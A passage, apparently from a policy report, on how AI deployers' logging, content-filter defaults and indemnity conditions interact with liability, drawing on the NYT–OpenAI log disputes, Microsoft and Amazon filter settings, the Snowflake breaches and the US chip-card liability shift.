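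American federal courts apply a different rule, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. It applies when electronic information that a company should have preserved for an expected lawsuit is lost because the company did not take reasonable steps to keep it. If the loss harms the other side and nothing can replace the information, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge can also tell jurors to presume the information was unfavourable to the company, but only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of it.

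A retailer that had never logged its chats, and had no duty to, would generally not break this rule, but one that let automatic deletion continue after the newspaper's letter arrived might well break it. Both legal systems therefore tend to treat a company more leniently if it never made a log than if it withheld or destroyed one.

### What a log can cost

A plaintiff can use a deployer's own logs to prove the case against it. If the retailer's filter had flagged 400 dangerous answers about cleaning products in the spring and nobody had acted on them, the injured customer's lawyer would want every entry as evidence that the retailer had been warned.

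Someone can also steal the records. A shop that handles 1,000 conversations an hour, day and night, collects about 8.8 million a year. If it deleted each one after 30 days, a thief would find about 720,000.

European data protection law generally forbids businesses from keeping personal data longer than they need it for the purpose at hand, with some allowance for legal claims. AWS makes customers responsible for giving their users adequate privacy notices and obtaining any necessary consent. A shop that logs chats without telling visitors may also face the kind of privacy claim that Coalition has seen over chatbots.

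If a full log added a 0.1% yearly chance of a leak that cost $2 million, the expected loss would be $2,000 a year. That is more than the $1,600 the log was worth as proof, so the retailer would do better without it, unless it could keep the proof and discard most of the conversations.

### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The largest dispute over AI logs shows how far a court may go to get them. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, alleging, among other things, that ChatGPT's answers infringed its copyrights. Users' conversations therefore became evidence.

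OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after a user deletes it. In January 2025 the newspapers suing OpenAI asked the court to stop these erasures. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set deleted chats aside or anonymise them. She imagined a user who had used ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, then heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to delete the evidence.

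On May 13, 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). OpenAI objected that it already had tens of billions of conversations and that the deleted ones would add little. Wang upheld her order three days later, partly because OpenAI had not answered her point that deleted chats might differ from the rest. District Judge Sidney Stein kept the order in place in June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

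The order also covered businesses that had nothing to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that it applied to most ChatGPT subscriptions and to companies that built products on OpenAI's models, unless OpenAI had agreed to store none of their data. It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise. If our retailer had used OpenAI without such an agreement, OpenAI would have had to keep its shoppers' conversations for somebody else's case. The software developer Simon Willison thought paying customers might move to other providers for this reason.

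OpenAI's general duty to keep new logs ended on September 26, 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data on requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 websites that the newspapers had named. A business can therefore have its account singled out in a lawsuit between other companies.

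The two sides also fought over which logs OpenAI had to hand over. The newspapers had agreed to start with a sample of 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. In October 2025 OpenAI offered to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the newspapers' work. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, because a complete analysis also needed conversations that seemed irrelevant. One plausible reason is that calculating how often ChatGPT copied articles requires counting the conversations in which it didn't.

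OpenAI argued in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that disclosure on this scale could not be proportionate. Stein rejected OpenAI's objections in January 2026, including its argument about users' privacy, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. All dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A retailer that switches on a copied-text check in July should expect an opponent in a lawsuit to ask for its conversations from June.

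The newspapers asked for penalties that July. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) asks the judge to find that the logs show, or would have shown, substantial and systematic copying, to bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise, and to tell jurors that OpenAI deleted billions of logs. OpenAI called the newspapers' allegations "blatantly false" and said it was defending its users' privacy, according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026).

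The newspapers were suing the company that built the model, so few retailers will face a demand for millions of chats. But Anderson Kill's *OpenAI's Discovery Dispute* (2025) treats the case as relevant to any organisation that relies on AI tools, since courts are only starting to decide when a company must produce AI records.

### When the provider stores nothing

Some businesses fell outside Wang's order because they had zero data retention agreements with OpenAI. Under these agreements, OpenAI never logs the customer's questions or the model's answers, so it has nothing to preserve. It removes other business customers' content from its logs after 30 days.

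Providers use stored conversations partly to look for abuse. A provider that stores nothing can still check requests automatically as they pass through its system. But its staff can't go back and read a suspicious conversation, and they are less likely to notice someone extracting a book one harmless-looking paragraph at a time.

ConductAtlas records that in June 2026 Amazon clarified in its AWS terms that, for certain models, it stores questions and answers for up to 30 days, solely to detect abuse. Users of some Anthropic models must also let Amazon send their content to Anthropic for the same purpose. Amazon and Anthropic could then both have copies of a shopper's conversation, even if the retailer keeps none.

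A zero retention agreement doesn't stop the retailer from keeping its own log, and it makes that log more important, because no one else will have a copy. The retailer can then decide how long to keep each conversation, but it will also receive any opponent's demand for the records. If it leaves its own logging off too, it will have very little to show an insurer or a provider that asks for proof.

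### Why lawyers may not want a written report

After a serious failure, the retailer would want to find out what went wrong, but an honest report might be the most damaging document it owned. American law offers two ways to keep such a report from an opponent. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and work-product immunity protects material a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Companies that suffer a cyberattack therefore often have a lawyer hire the investigators.

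Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, studied how this affects investigations. Between 2020 and 2022 they held 69 interviews, each lasting 30 to 60 minutes, with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They took notes because recording made people uncomfortable, and later sent participants a summary to check. They also coded the lawyers' answers to 24 questions.

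None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Several lawyers changed their practice after a 2020 court ruling forced the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report. One of them had wanted written reports about 75% of the time before the ruling, and afterwards went without them at least about 75% of the time.

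Lawyers particularly disliked written recommendations. One described an investigator who suggests nine improvements to a client that makes only three. If one of the other six would have stopped the next attack, the list becomes evidence of negligence.

Investigators thought this secrecy made companies less safe. Staff had no document to show when they asked managers for money, and one investigator pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 internet addresses that a client needs to block. Many lawyers said spoken advice was enough, though some colleagues disagreed. Lawyers were also least likely to want a report when a company's security had been very poor, so those companies often had the least written material to learn from.

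Lawyers also routinely refused to give insurers written findings, for fear of losing the legal protection. AI insurers could face the same obstacle as they try to learn which safety features prevent claims.

The interviews show how lawyers and investigators describe these practices but, as Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge, can't establish how common the practices are or exactly what causes them. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) added data on commercial relationships and an online workshop to check the findings, but it also rests on 69 interviews and shares three authors with the first study, so it is not independent confirmation. The findings may not apply outside the United States. Woods told The Stack that the extreme approach is much less common in the UK, where lawsuits over data breaches matter less.

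AI incidents seem likely to create similar pressure, though privilege would protect less of the evidence. The retailer's chat logs are ordinary business records, and sending them to a lawyer doesn't make them privileged. Routine testing has little protection either. When the health insurer Premera tried to withhold audits from before its 2015 breach, a court treated them as normal business work, even though Premera had put lawyers in charge of them. The law firm Debevoise's guide *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) describes the resulting "Catch-22" in which a company should hire its investigators before an attack so that they know its systems, but doing so may weaken its claim to privilege afterwards.

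The test report that Microsoft requires could easily run into this problem. Suppose the retailer's staff got the assistant to copy 12 newspaper articles before launch and fixed the cause in nine cases. Microsoft needs the report to decide whether to defend the retailer, but the newspaper would also want it because of the three unfixed cases. A cautious lawyer might ask for a less thorough test. In Schwarcz and colleagues' interviews, some lawyers did tone down security assessments made before any attack, but most participants thought the benefits of testing far outweighed the legal risk.

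### Keeping the proof without keeping everything

The retailer could log its settings and filter results without the text of any conversation, which would leave out most of what a thief or a privacy regulator would care about. To connect a disputed answer to a log entry, it could store a digital fingerprint of each answer, a short code that a program computes from the text. If the newspaper produced the copied review, the retailer could compute its fingerprint and look for a match.

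The fingerprints won't match if the newspaper's copy differs by a single character. An expert can't run a fingerprint through a filter to see whether the filter would have caught the answer. Amazon might still ask what the shopper typed.

Keeping logs for a short time preserves the text while it is most useful. But an American copyright owner generally has three years to sue, so many claims could arrive after a 30-day log has been deleted. The retailer could combine the two approaches by deleting ordinary conversations after 30 days and keeping settings and fingerprints for several years. It would also need a way to stop the deletion as soon as somebody complained.

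| What the retailer keeps | Can it show the filter was on? | Can an expert retest the answer? | Conversations a thief could take |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text and settings for three years | Yes | Yes | About 26 million |
| All text and settings for 30 days | Only for recent answers | Only for recent answers | About 720,000 |
| Settings and fingerprints for three years | Yes, if the fingerprint matches | No | None |
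| Text for 30 days, settings and fingerprints for three years | Yes, if the text or fingerprint matches | Only for recent answers | About 720,000 |

With the earlier figures, the combined approach would be the best value if the cost of a leak were proportional to the number of conversations taken. Keeping a month of text instead of a year's would lower the expected loss from $2,000 to about $164 a year. The retailer could then afford to lose some of the $1,600 that complete records were worth.

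A provider or an insurer may suspect that the retailer edited its log after the complaint. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. The retailer also has to give the latest fingerprint to an outsider regularly, or it could rebuild the whole chain without detection. If the chain contains only fingerprints, the retailer can delete a customer's words without breaking it. None of this proves that an entry was true when the software wrote it. The chain would still be intact if the system had been set up to report "filter on" whether or not the filter was running.

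These designs don't make it any safer to write down why a failure happened. Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the material that investigators produce after an attack, whether or not a lawyer hired them. In exchange, companies would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Courts would also restrict the use of a company's later improvements as evidence against it. An injured customer would still get the facts about the retailer's filter but could not use the engineers' frank discussion of how to fix it.

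Trout and colleagues propose a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, modelled on NASA's aviation database. Disclosure would be compulsory only for severe incidents. A voluntary database would mostly contain what companies were willing to report, so it could not show how often filters fail.

Schwarcz and colleagues also suggest that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. The report would give insurers the information that breach lawyers now withhold. But without the kind of protection the researchers propose, the retailer might have to get its claim paid by writing a report that its opponent could use as its best evidence.

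## How deployers set and leave defaults

A log can show that the retailer's filter was off on June 3 without showing that anyone decided to switch it off. The filter may have been off when the engineer opened the account, and nobody changed it afterwards. An insurance condition works by changing what deployers decide, so its effect depends on how often they make a decision about the setting.

### Microsoft's changing defaults

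In November 2023, Microsoft added a jailbreak detector and checks for copied material to its service for building on OpenAI's models. The service's filters for violence, hate, sex and self-harm were already on by default. The copied-material checks were off by default, according to a Microsoft blog post, *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service* (Zarfati, 2023).

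In November 2024, Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* gave conflicting defaults for jailbreak detection and both copied-material checks. The opening paragraph described all three as off by default, while a table further down listed them as "On". The page also stated that customers needed some of these features for copyright cover in certain cases. If the opening paragraph was right, a business could build a writing assistant, accept every default and have no copyright cover.

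Most likely, somebody updated the table and forgot the paragraph, which would mean the default changed between November 2023 and November 2024. Microsoft could plausibly have changed it when it released the copied-text check for general use in September 2024, but the announcement, *GA release of Protected Material Detection in Azure AI Content Safety* (Shao, 2024), doesn't mention defaults.

In June 2026, Microsoft listed the jailbreak detector and both copied-material checks among the defaults for text models. The list did not include the detector for indirect attacks, although the 2024 table had marked that "On" too. It also left out the grounding check, which was off by default in February 2025, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*. Customers must format their documents in a particular way before they can use either missing feature, so Microsoft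 may not be able to switch them on for everybody.

A retailer that wants Microsoft's copyright indemnity still has to check two things. The first is whether the jailbreak detector is in blocking mode, which the indemnity requires for open-ended writing, because the list of defaults gives no separate mode for the detector. The second is whether the defaults for its type of model include the checks for copied material. The list includes neither check for chat models that accept images, so an engineer who upgraded the assistant to let shoppers send photos of a broken lamp might lose a required check without changing any setting.

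Since November 2023, any Microsoft customer has been able to loosen the filters for violence, hate, sex and self-harm until they block only the most severe material, but needs approval to switch them partly or fully off. Any customer can switch off the jailbreak detector and the copied-material checks without approval, even though Microsoft's copyright promise depends on them. One plausible reason for the difference is that hateful output embarrasses Microsoft whatever the contract says, whereas Microsoft may not have to pay if a customer has dropped a required copyright check.

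### GitHub and Amazon

A company can use a single setting to control GitHub's filter for matching code company-wide. Programmers with a personal subscription choose whether to allow or block suggestions that match public code, but those whose employer provides the subscription inherit the employer's setting and can't change it, according to GitHub. If someone works for two organisations with different settings, GitHub applies the stricter one.

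Microsoft's *Explore contractual protections in GitHub Copilot and disabling matching public code* lists the menu steps administrators can follow to block Copilot suggestions that match public code. This suggests that companies may have to turn blocking on themselves, though it doesn't establish the default. A company that allows matches has to rely on its programmers to check the licences GitHub cites. Central control makes the contract easier to follow, because one administrator who knows the terms can choose the setting for thousands of programmers.

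Amazon runs no filter until the customer sets one up. A retailer that never opened the settings page would have seven filters and detectors running on a Microsoft text model and none on an Amazon one. To meet the filter condition in Amazon's indemnity, that retailer would have to set up filtering itself.

### What scans of real systems show

The best evidence would be a count of the businesses that run each filter. Providers could compile this from their own records, but none seems to have published it. The closest substitute comes from companies that scan their customers' cloud systems for security problems.

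Tenable's *Cloud AI Risk Report 2025* (2025) examined notebooks, which are online workspaces where engineers write and run code. Among organisations that used Amazon's SageMaker, a service for building AI models, 91% had at least one notebook with the default setting of root access, which gives full control of the machine. Among those that used Google's Vertex AI notebooks, 77% had at least one that ran under a default account with more permissions than it needed. Tenable sells cloud security products, so it benefits when such findings look alarming.

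Counting organisations with at least one notebook on the default may make the default look more common than it is. If engineers left only one notebook in ten on the default, an organisation with 23 notebooks would still have about a 91% chance of having at least one on it. The figure shows that almost no company changes the default everywhere, not that most notebooks are on it.

Defaults can also remain in place after people stop using them. One example is a role, which is a set of permissions that a service can use. Tenable (2026) found abandoned default roles for SageMaker in 73% of organisations and for Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, in 70%.

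Engineers may not know that they have accepted a default. Cloud services often run on top of other services, and Tenable's *The AI Security Dilemma* describes how a risky setting in a lower layer can pass to the AI service above it. Similarly, a retailer might buy a finished assistant from a software company that rents the model. The retailer would get the software company's filter settings and might never see them.

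These scans probably overstate how often deployers leave content filters at their default settings. Root access doesn't inconvenience anybody, so nothing reminds engineers daily to change it, but people notice a filter that rejects customers.

Surveys cover AI safety more directly but measure it less precisely. In one cited by Trout and colleagues, only a fifth of businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. In another, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. Trout and colleagues see a disconnect between these results, but a business can have every filter on without a mature governance system, or have a mature system with the filters off. Businesses don't seem indifferent to risk, since about 60% of business leaders in a further survey said they had deliberately slowed their use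 of AI because they worried about errors.

### The Snowflake breaches

Snowflake stores data for other businesses, which access it online. In early 2024 its customers could choose whether to use multi-factor login, which cyber insurers often require, and many didn't use it.

Between about April and June that year, criminals broke into customers' accounts. They stole data from at least 165 organisations, including 560 million customer records from Ticketmaster, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025). The security firm Mandiant traced every incident it handled to compromised customer credentials, such as stolen passwords, and found no evidence that the thieves had come in through Snowflake's own systems, BTW Media reports. Jungco (2026), in *Snowflake Hacker Pleads Guilty in 100M-Person Breach*, puts the number of people affected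 at 100 million or more, while the lawsuits allege more than 500 million.

Snowflake changed its product in stages. In July 2024 it introduced an option to make multi-factor login mandatory, but each customer had to turn it on (Allen, 2024, *Snowflake Responds to Major Data Breach with Multifactor Authentication (MFA) Option*). Later, according to BTW Media, Snowflake made multi-factor login the default for human users in new accounts. Among customers who did nothing, this protected only new ones. It would have helped the 2024 victims only if Snowflake had introduced it before they signed up.

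Consumers sued both Snowflake and the businesses that stored their data there. One early lawsuit, *Gianne v Neiman Marcus complaint* (2024), alleges that Snowflake did not automatically require multi-factor login. In October 2024, a judicial panel sent the federal cases to Judge Brian Morris in Montana. The panel expected Snowflake's own practices to be particularly important because the plaintiffs all alleged that Snowflake and its customers shared responsibility for protecting the data (US District Court for the District of Montana, *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation*).

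In late October 2025 Morris refused to dismiss negligence and other claims against Snowflake, Ticketmaster and the loan website LendingTree (Grande, *Snowflake, Clients Can't Escape MDL Over Cloud Data Breach*, 2025). Claims under consumer or privacy laws in California, Montana and Massachusetts also survived (MLex, *US data breach lawsuits against Snowflake, Ticketmaster move forward*, 2025). Parents and students from Los Angeles, whose school district had also lost data, could also proceed with their claims (Bloomberg Law, *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs*, 2025).

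None of these rulings found Snowflake at fault for leaving the feature optional. At that stage, a judge generally assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim.

For some plaintiffs, no court will decide the question. Advance Auto Parts, a Snowflake customer, agreed to pay $10 million to settle claims against it, according to the US District Court for the District of Montana's *Amended Order Granting Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Preliminary Approval*. In December 2025, at the joint request of both sides, the court permanently dismissed those plaintiffs' claims against Snowflake in its *Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs* (2025). It did the same that day for the claims of Neiman Marcus customers.

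The remaining cases have continued to go badly for Snowflake's customers. In 2026 the judge ordered Ticketmaster to hand over material about its investigation and security spending, and fined it $5,000 for "discovery abuses", according to Law360's *Ticketmaster Can't Shield Breach Probe In Snowflake MDL*. By early November a federal appeals court had ruled that LendingTree could not force its users into arbitration, because the design of its websites prevented "mutual assent" to their terms, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Says Lending Co. Can't Arbitrate In Snowflake MDL*. A retailer that signed a business contract with an AI provider probably couldn't escape a filter condition by arguing that it never agreed to the terms.

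A Snowflake shareholder's May 2026 complaint alleges that "roadblocks" in the company's system made it harder for customers to adopt multi-factor login, while Snowflake called those customers solely responsible for their own security (The D&O Diary, *Cybersecurity Related Securities Suit Hits Cloud Data Storage Company*, 2026). It also alleges that Snowflake had told the Montana court it had no duty to protect its customers from a breach, and that the court rejected this argument. The D&O Diary, a blog about lawsuits against company directors and officers, finds the complaint scattershot and notes that it came almost three years after the start of the period it covers.

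The alleged roadblocks could matter a great deal to a court deciding who was at fault. Snowflake could argue, as the school bus manufacturer did, that large buyers such as AT&T and Ticketmaster were well placed to decide against the feature. That argument is much weaker if they wanted the feature and couldn't easily use it.

There is also a practical argument for holding Snowflake responsible. BTW Media points out that Snowflake controlled the defaults, the login system and the security guidance, and no single customer could change these for everyone. One decision by Snowflake could have replaced at least 165 decisions by its customers, which would make Snowflake the cheapest cost avoider in Calabresi's sense.

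An AI provider is in a similar position, but its features are harder to impose. Multi-factor login takes an employee a few seconds and rarely blocks legitimate users, while a content filter can repeatedly reject harmless questions. Even Snowflake limited its new default to human users, since a program that logs in automatically can't type a code from a phone.

### Why a default lasts

To change a default, somebody has to find the setting, learn what it does, test the result and take responsibility for it. Suppose this review costs the retailer $2,500 in staff time, and the retailer has to repeat it every year because models and contracts keep changing. In the earlier example, a filter that cost $8,000 a year was worth $6,000 with no cover, $600 with unconditional cover and $9,600 with cover that required the filter.

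| Type of cover | Yearly gain from the better setting | If the filter starts on | If the filter starts off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 from switching it off | Stays on | Stays off |
| Unconditional | $7,400 from switching it off | The retailer switches it off | Stays off |
| Only if the filter is on | $1,600 from switching it on | Stays on | Stays off |

In the first and last rows, the gain is less than the cost of the review, so the deployer keeps the default. The last row is a problem for anyone who relies on conditions of cover, because the condition makes the filter worth running but doesn't make the review worthwhile for the retailer. A small shop with no engineer would have to pay a consultant for the review, so defaults probably matter most to small deployers.

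An engineer can also mistake a default for advice. Microsoft chose its defaults without seeing the retailer's catalogue, and it tells customers to do their own testing. But on the same page it describes the defaults as providing "a responsible experience by default", so an engineer could reasonably conclude that an expert had already considered which settings to use.

False blocks, by contrast, give deployers a reason to loosen filters or turn them off. An overcautious filter can bring complaints on its first day, while a missing one causes no trouble until something goes wrong. On Microsoft's support forum, Varshney (2025) told a customer that the default filters sometimes block legitimate text, and suggested a custom filter with different thresholds. Din (2026), another forum user, advised a deployer to disable both attack detectors, calling them "notorious for over-triggering on legitimate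 requests".

The two forum posts show how a deployer might come to abandon a default, though not how common this is. An engineer sees an error message, searches for it and follows an answer that makes it go away. An engineer who followed Din's advice for a writing assistant would also switch off a detector that Microsoft requires for copyright cover. If this pattern is typical, deployers are more likely to switch off a feature that is on by default than to switch on one that is off by default.

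### Who reads the contract and who sets the filter

The person who could catch that mistake often works in another department. In a large company, a lawyer or purchasing manager may read the contract before anyone has built the assistant, and an engineer may choose the filters months later. In a small shop, the owner may accept the terms without anyone reading them.

A provider can help deployers by stating the condition for legal cover next to the setting it applies to. Microsoft did this in its 2024 guide by including one sentence about copyright cover on the page that showed engineers how to change the filters.

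A partial reminder can mislead, though. In April 2026, Microsoft's overview of content filtering still listed the jailbreak detector and the copied-material checks as optional. It said that copyright cover may require the check for code, but not that cover for open-ended writing requires two features. An engineer who read the overview carefully and knew that the assistant wrote no code might conclude that the assistant needed none of these features.

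A warning on the switch itself would be harder to miss than a contract term, especially if it named the uses for which turning off the feature could end the company's cover. The company could also limit who can change the setting, as GitHub's inherited settings do for code. Neither measure requires the engineer to read the contract.

### A condition compared with a default

An insurance condition that requires a safety feature influences only the deployers who know about the condition. Switching the feature on by default also reaches the rest, so a default works better for features that need no set-up, such as jailbreak detectors.

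Other precautions require work from the deployer. Microsoft can't write the retailer's test report or supply an employee to approve refunds. The retailer also has to prepare its returns policy before a grounding check can compare answers with it. A provider or an insurer has to give the retailer a reason to do this work, and an insurer can do so by making it a condition of cover.

The default and the condition on cover also work well together, because the default gets the filter running and the condition gives the retailer a reason to keep it on despite complaints. Suppose the filter starts on, and a run of false blocks raises its yearly cost from $8,000 to $9,000. A retailer with no cover would now switch it off, because doing so would gain it $3,000, more than the $2,500 cost of review. If cover depended on the filter, the filter would still be worth $9,600, more than it costs, and the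 retailer would keep it.

Providers have some reason to require a safety feature by contract rather than switch it on by default. A contract term costs the provider very little, whereas a protective default uses computing power, generates support requests and may send some customers to a rival that blocks less. A provider's defaults may therefore be a better guide than its contract to how much it wants customers to use a feature.

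Requiring approval is stronger than either, since it stops an engineer from switching off a filter on impulse. It also creates a record of who asked and why. But when customers can't get approval, the requirement works as a ban, as it does for most businesses when Microsoft accepts no new managed customers.

### The case for an off switch

Some deployers need to loosen safety settings, so it would be a mistake for a provider to solve the problem of neglected settings by locking every safety feature on. By default, Microsoft's violence filter blocks medium-severity text, including historical references to genocide that don't endorse it. A museum's assistant might therefore be unable to answer a pupil's question about the Holocaust. The self-harm filter's medium category includes people's wishes about suicide or personal experiences of it, so an assistant on a crisis line might fail to reply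 to the people it was there to help.

Both organisations could fix this without approval by blocking only high-severity text. A company that uses a model to screen social media posts for hate speech would have to allow high-severity text too, because the model has to read the worst posts to classify them.

Filters also work better for some deployers than for others. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters specifically on eight languages, and warns that quality may vary in other languages. The eight include German but not Polish, so the same default may wrongly block more text, or miss more harmful text, for a shop in Warsaw than for one in Berlin. The Warsaw shop might do better with a Polish company's filter, but running both filters would slow every answer.

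Letting businesses switch features off can also help providers improve them. If hundreds of pharmacies disable the same filter, the provider learns that the filter handles questions about painkillers badly. A provider that locks the filter on may hear about the problem only from customers who complain.

These arguments are strongest when the deployer bears the loss itself or has a good substitute in place, and much weaker when the loss falls on people who had no say in the setting. Ticketmaster's customers, for example, couldn't see how it logged in to Snowflake, and a shopper can't see which filters a retailer runs.

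A provider could therefore still let customers turn the feature off, but ask whoever does so to give a reason and name the precaution that will replace it. The provider could send a copy of the answers to whoever signed the contract. Answering would take the pharmacy's engineer a few minutes, and the copy would give the legal department a chance to object before the company lost its copyright cover.

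## What happened when other industries tied liability to a safety feature

AI indemnities and insurance policies are too new to show whether their conditions change the settings deployers choose. The closest comparison is payment cards, where a simple rule tied liability to one safety feature and millions of shops had to respond. Online payments, data encryption and hospital software show how such rules can go wrong.

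### Chips on payment cards

A criminal can copy the magnetic stripe of a payment card onto a blank card and use it to buy things. A chip makes this much harder because it creates a new code for every purchase, so a copied code is useless. Many countries adopted chips in the 2000s, often because their governments pushed for it. The US government did not push for chips, so card networks such as Visa and Mastercard changed who paid for fraud.

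Until October 2015, the bank that issued a card generally paid for counterfeit fraud in shops. After that, under a kind of rule called a liability shift, the shop paid if the card had a chip that the shop's terminal couldn't read. If both sides had adopted chips, or neither had, the bank generally still paid.

Nobody had to sue to enforce the liability rule. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) explains that a cardholder reports the fraud to the bank, and the bank takes the money back through the company that processes the shop's payments. The shop then has to dispute this "chargeback" if it wants the money returned.

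A new terminal needed certification before it could process chip payments. In October 2015, some small and medium-sized shops already had new terminals but were still liable because they were waiting for certification. Visa gave them some relief until April 2018. For example, from July 2016 banks could not charge back counterfeit purchases under $25.

The Congressional Research Service's *The EMV Chip Card Transition* (2016) put the total cost of switching to chip cards at $6 billion or more, although customers only had to insert a card instead of swiping it.

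US storefronts adopted chip cards quickly. The share accepting them rose from about 9% when the liability rule began to 36% a year later (Visa, 2016), 59% in December 2017 (Visa, 2017) and 80% in June 2019 (Visa, 2019).

In the rule's first year, the shops that Hayashi and colleagues studied lost $9.24 to fraud on every $10,000 of in-person magnetic-stripe payments made without a PIN. They lost two cents per $10,000 on chip payments, mainly because the bank now paid for the fraud. A shop with $1 million of these stripe sales could therefore save about $922 a year by moving them to chip, and would recover the price of a $500 terminal in about seven months.

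Businesses that lost more on magnetic-stripe payments also tended to switch to chip faster. Department stores lost $25.43 per $10,000 of stripe payments and took 32% of their in-person sales by chip, while restaurants lost $2.99 and took 13%.

### The exemption for fuel pumps

Petrol stations help test whether shops bought chip terminals because of the liability rule or would have bought them anyway as their old ones wore out. The networks exempted fuel pumps from the counterfeit rule until October 2020, but not the shops inside the stations. Visa's *Time to Upgrade to EMV® at the Pump*, published before that deadline, reports that 84% of payments in the shops could use a chip, compared with 6% at the pumps. Counterfeit fraud fell by 46% in a year at stations that accepted chips indoors, and rose by 36% at the pumps.

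The same businesses often ran both pumps and counter terminals, so the gap is good evidence that the rule mattered. Pumps are harder to upgrade, though, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of liability. Convenience Store News reported that 60% of fuel retailers surveyed in early 2020 named cost as the main reason for delay. A little more than half had no chip-reading pumps at any site, down from 70% a year earlier, which suggests the approaching deadline had some effect.

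The networks then postponed the deadline to April 2021 because of the pandemic. Even so, only 48% of fuel merchants in another survey were ready by the new deadline, according to Convenience Store News. Equipment makers and technicians had long backlogs. An AI deployer can switch on a filter without waiting for a technician, so a condition of cover could in principle work faster than the chip rule did.

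Criminals took advantage of the exemption. By the end of 2019, fuel pumps accounted for 17% of the in-person fraud losses that US banks and merchants reported to Mastercard. A rule that covers only some systems can push attackers towards the others. The same could happen if a retailer protected its website assistant but not its phone app.

### Whether chips reduced fraud

Visa reported that between September 2015 and March 2019, counterfeit losses fell by 87% at shops that had adopted chips and by 62% across all US shops. The 62% figure is the better guide, because some of the criminals who left the shops with chips moved to shops without them.

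Data on debit cards are much less encouraging. They come from Fumiko Hayashi's work for the Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, which uses reports from large card issuers. Chip payments rose from less than 5% of in-person debit spending in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022. The table shows what happened to fraud, including 2023 figures from Hayashi's update. Networks such as Star and NYCE traditionally ask for a PIN, while Visa, Mastercard and Discover traditionally asked for a signature.

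| Fraud per $10,000 of in-person debit spending | 2015 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, Visa, Mastercard and Discover | $9.00 | $9.10 | $8.00 |
| Counterfeit cards, PIN networks | $3.20 | $1.70 | $2.20 |
| Lost or stolen cards, Visa, Mastercard and Discover | $1.60 | $4.50 | $4.80 |
| Lost or stolen cards, PIN networks | $1.10 | $1.60 | $2.20 |

The two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Visa counted dollars lost on its own credit and debit cards and stopped in 2019. Hayashi calculated rates for debit cards only and had to estimate how much of the spending was in person. Still, it is surprising that counterfeit fraud remained so high when chip use was nearly universal.

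One likely reason is that cards kept their magnetic stripe. A criminal can put a damaged chip on a counterfeit card so that the terminal falls back to reading the stripe, which bypasses the chip's protection even when the business has chip reading switched on.

Fraud with lost and stolen cards rose for a simpler reason, which is that a chip can't verify that the person using a card is its owner. A PIN can help, and many other countries introduced chips and PINs together. Visa, Mastercard and Discover let Americans sign instead, and dropped even the signature requirement in 2018. Visa's liability shift covered only counterfeit fraud. Mastercard and Discover also shifted losses from lost and stolen cards, but that evidently wasn't enough to make PINs standard.

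Many countries also saw online fraud surge after they introduced chips, because criminals moved online, where chips didn't help. The US evidence is mixed. Hayashi and colleagues report a Federal Reserve Board finding that the online fraud rate for credit cards rose from $15.50 per $10,000 in 2015 to $18.70 in 2016. But online debit fraud had been rising before 2015 and did not speed up much afterwards, according to Hayashi's paper on online fraud for the Kansas City Fed. She suggests that American criminals had less reason to move online because in-person fraud was still fairly easy, and that US companies already had good tools against online fraud.

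The rule changed who paid. By 2021, shops bore $7.90 of in-person fraud per $10,000 on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover debit networks, and banks bore $4.30. Cardholders' share also rose, to $2.50, although no rule about their liability had changed. Hayashi could not explain this. Banks may have become stricter about refunds, or customers may have taken longer to report fraud.

### Checking the buyer's identity online

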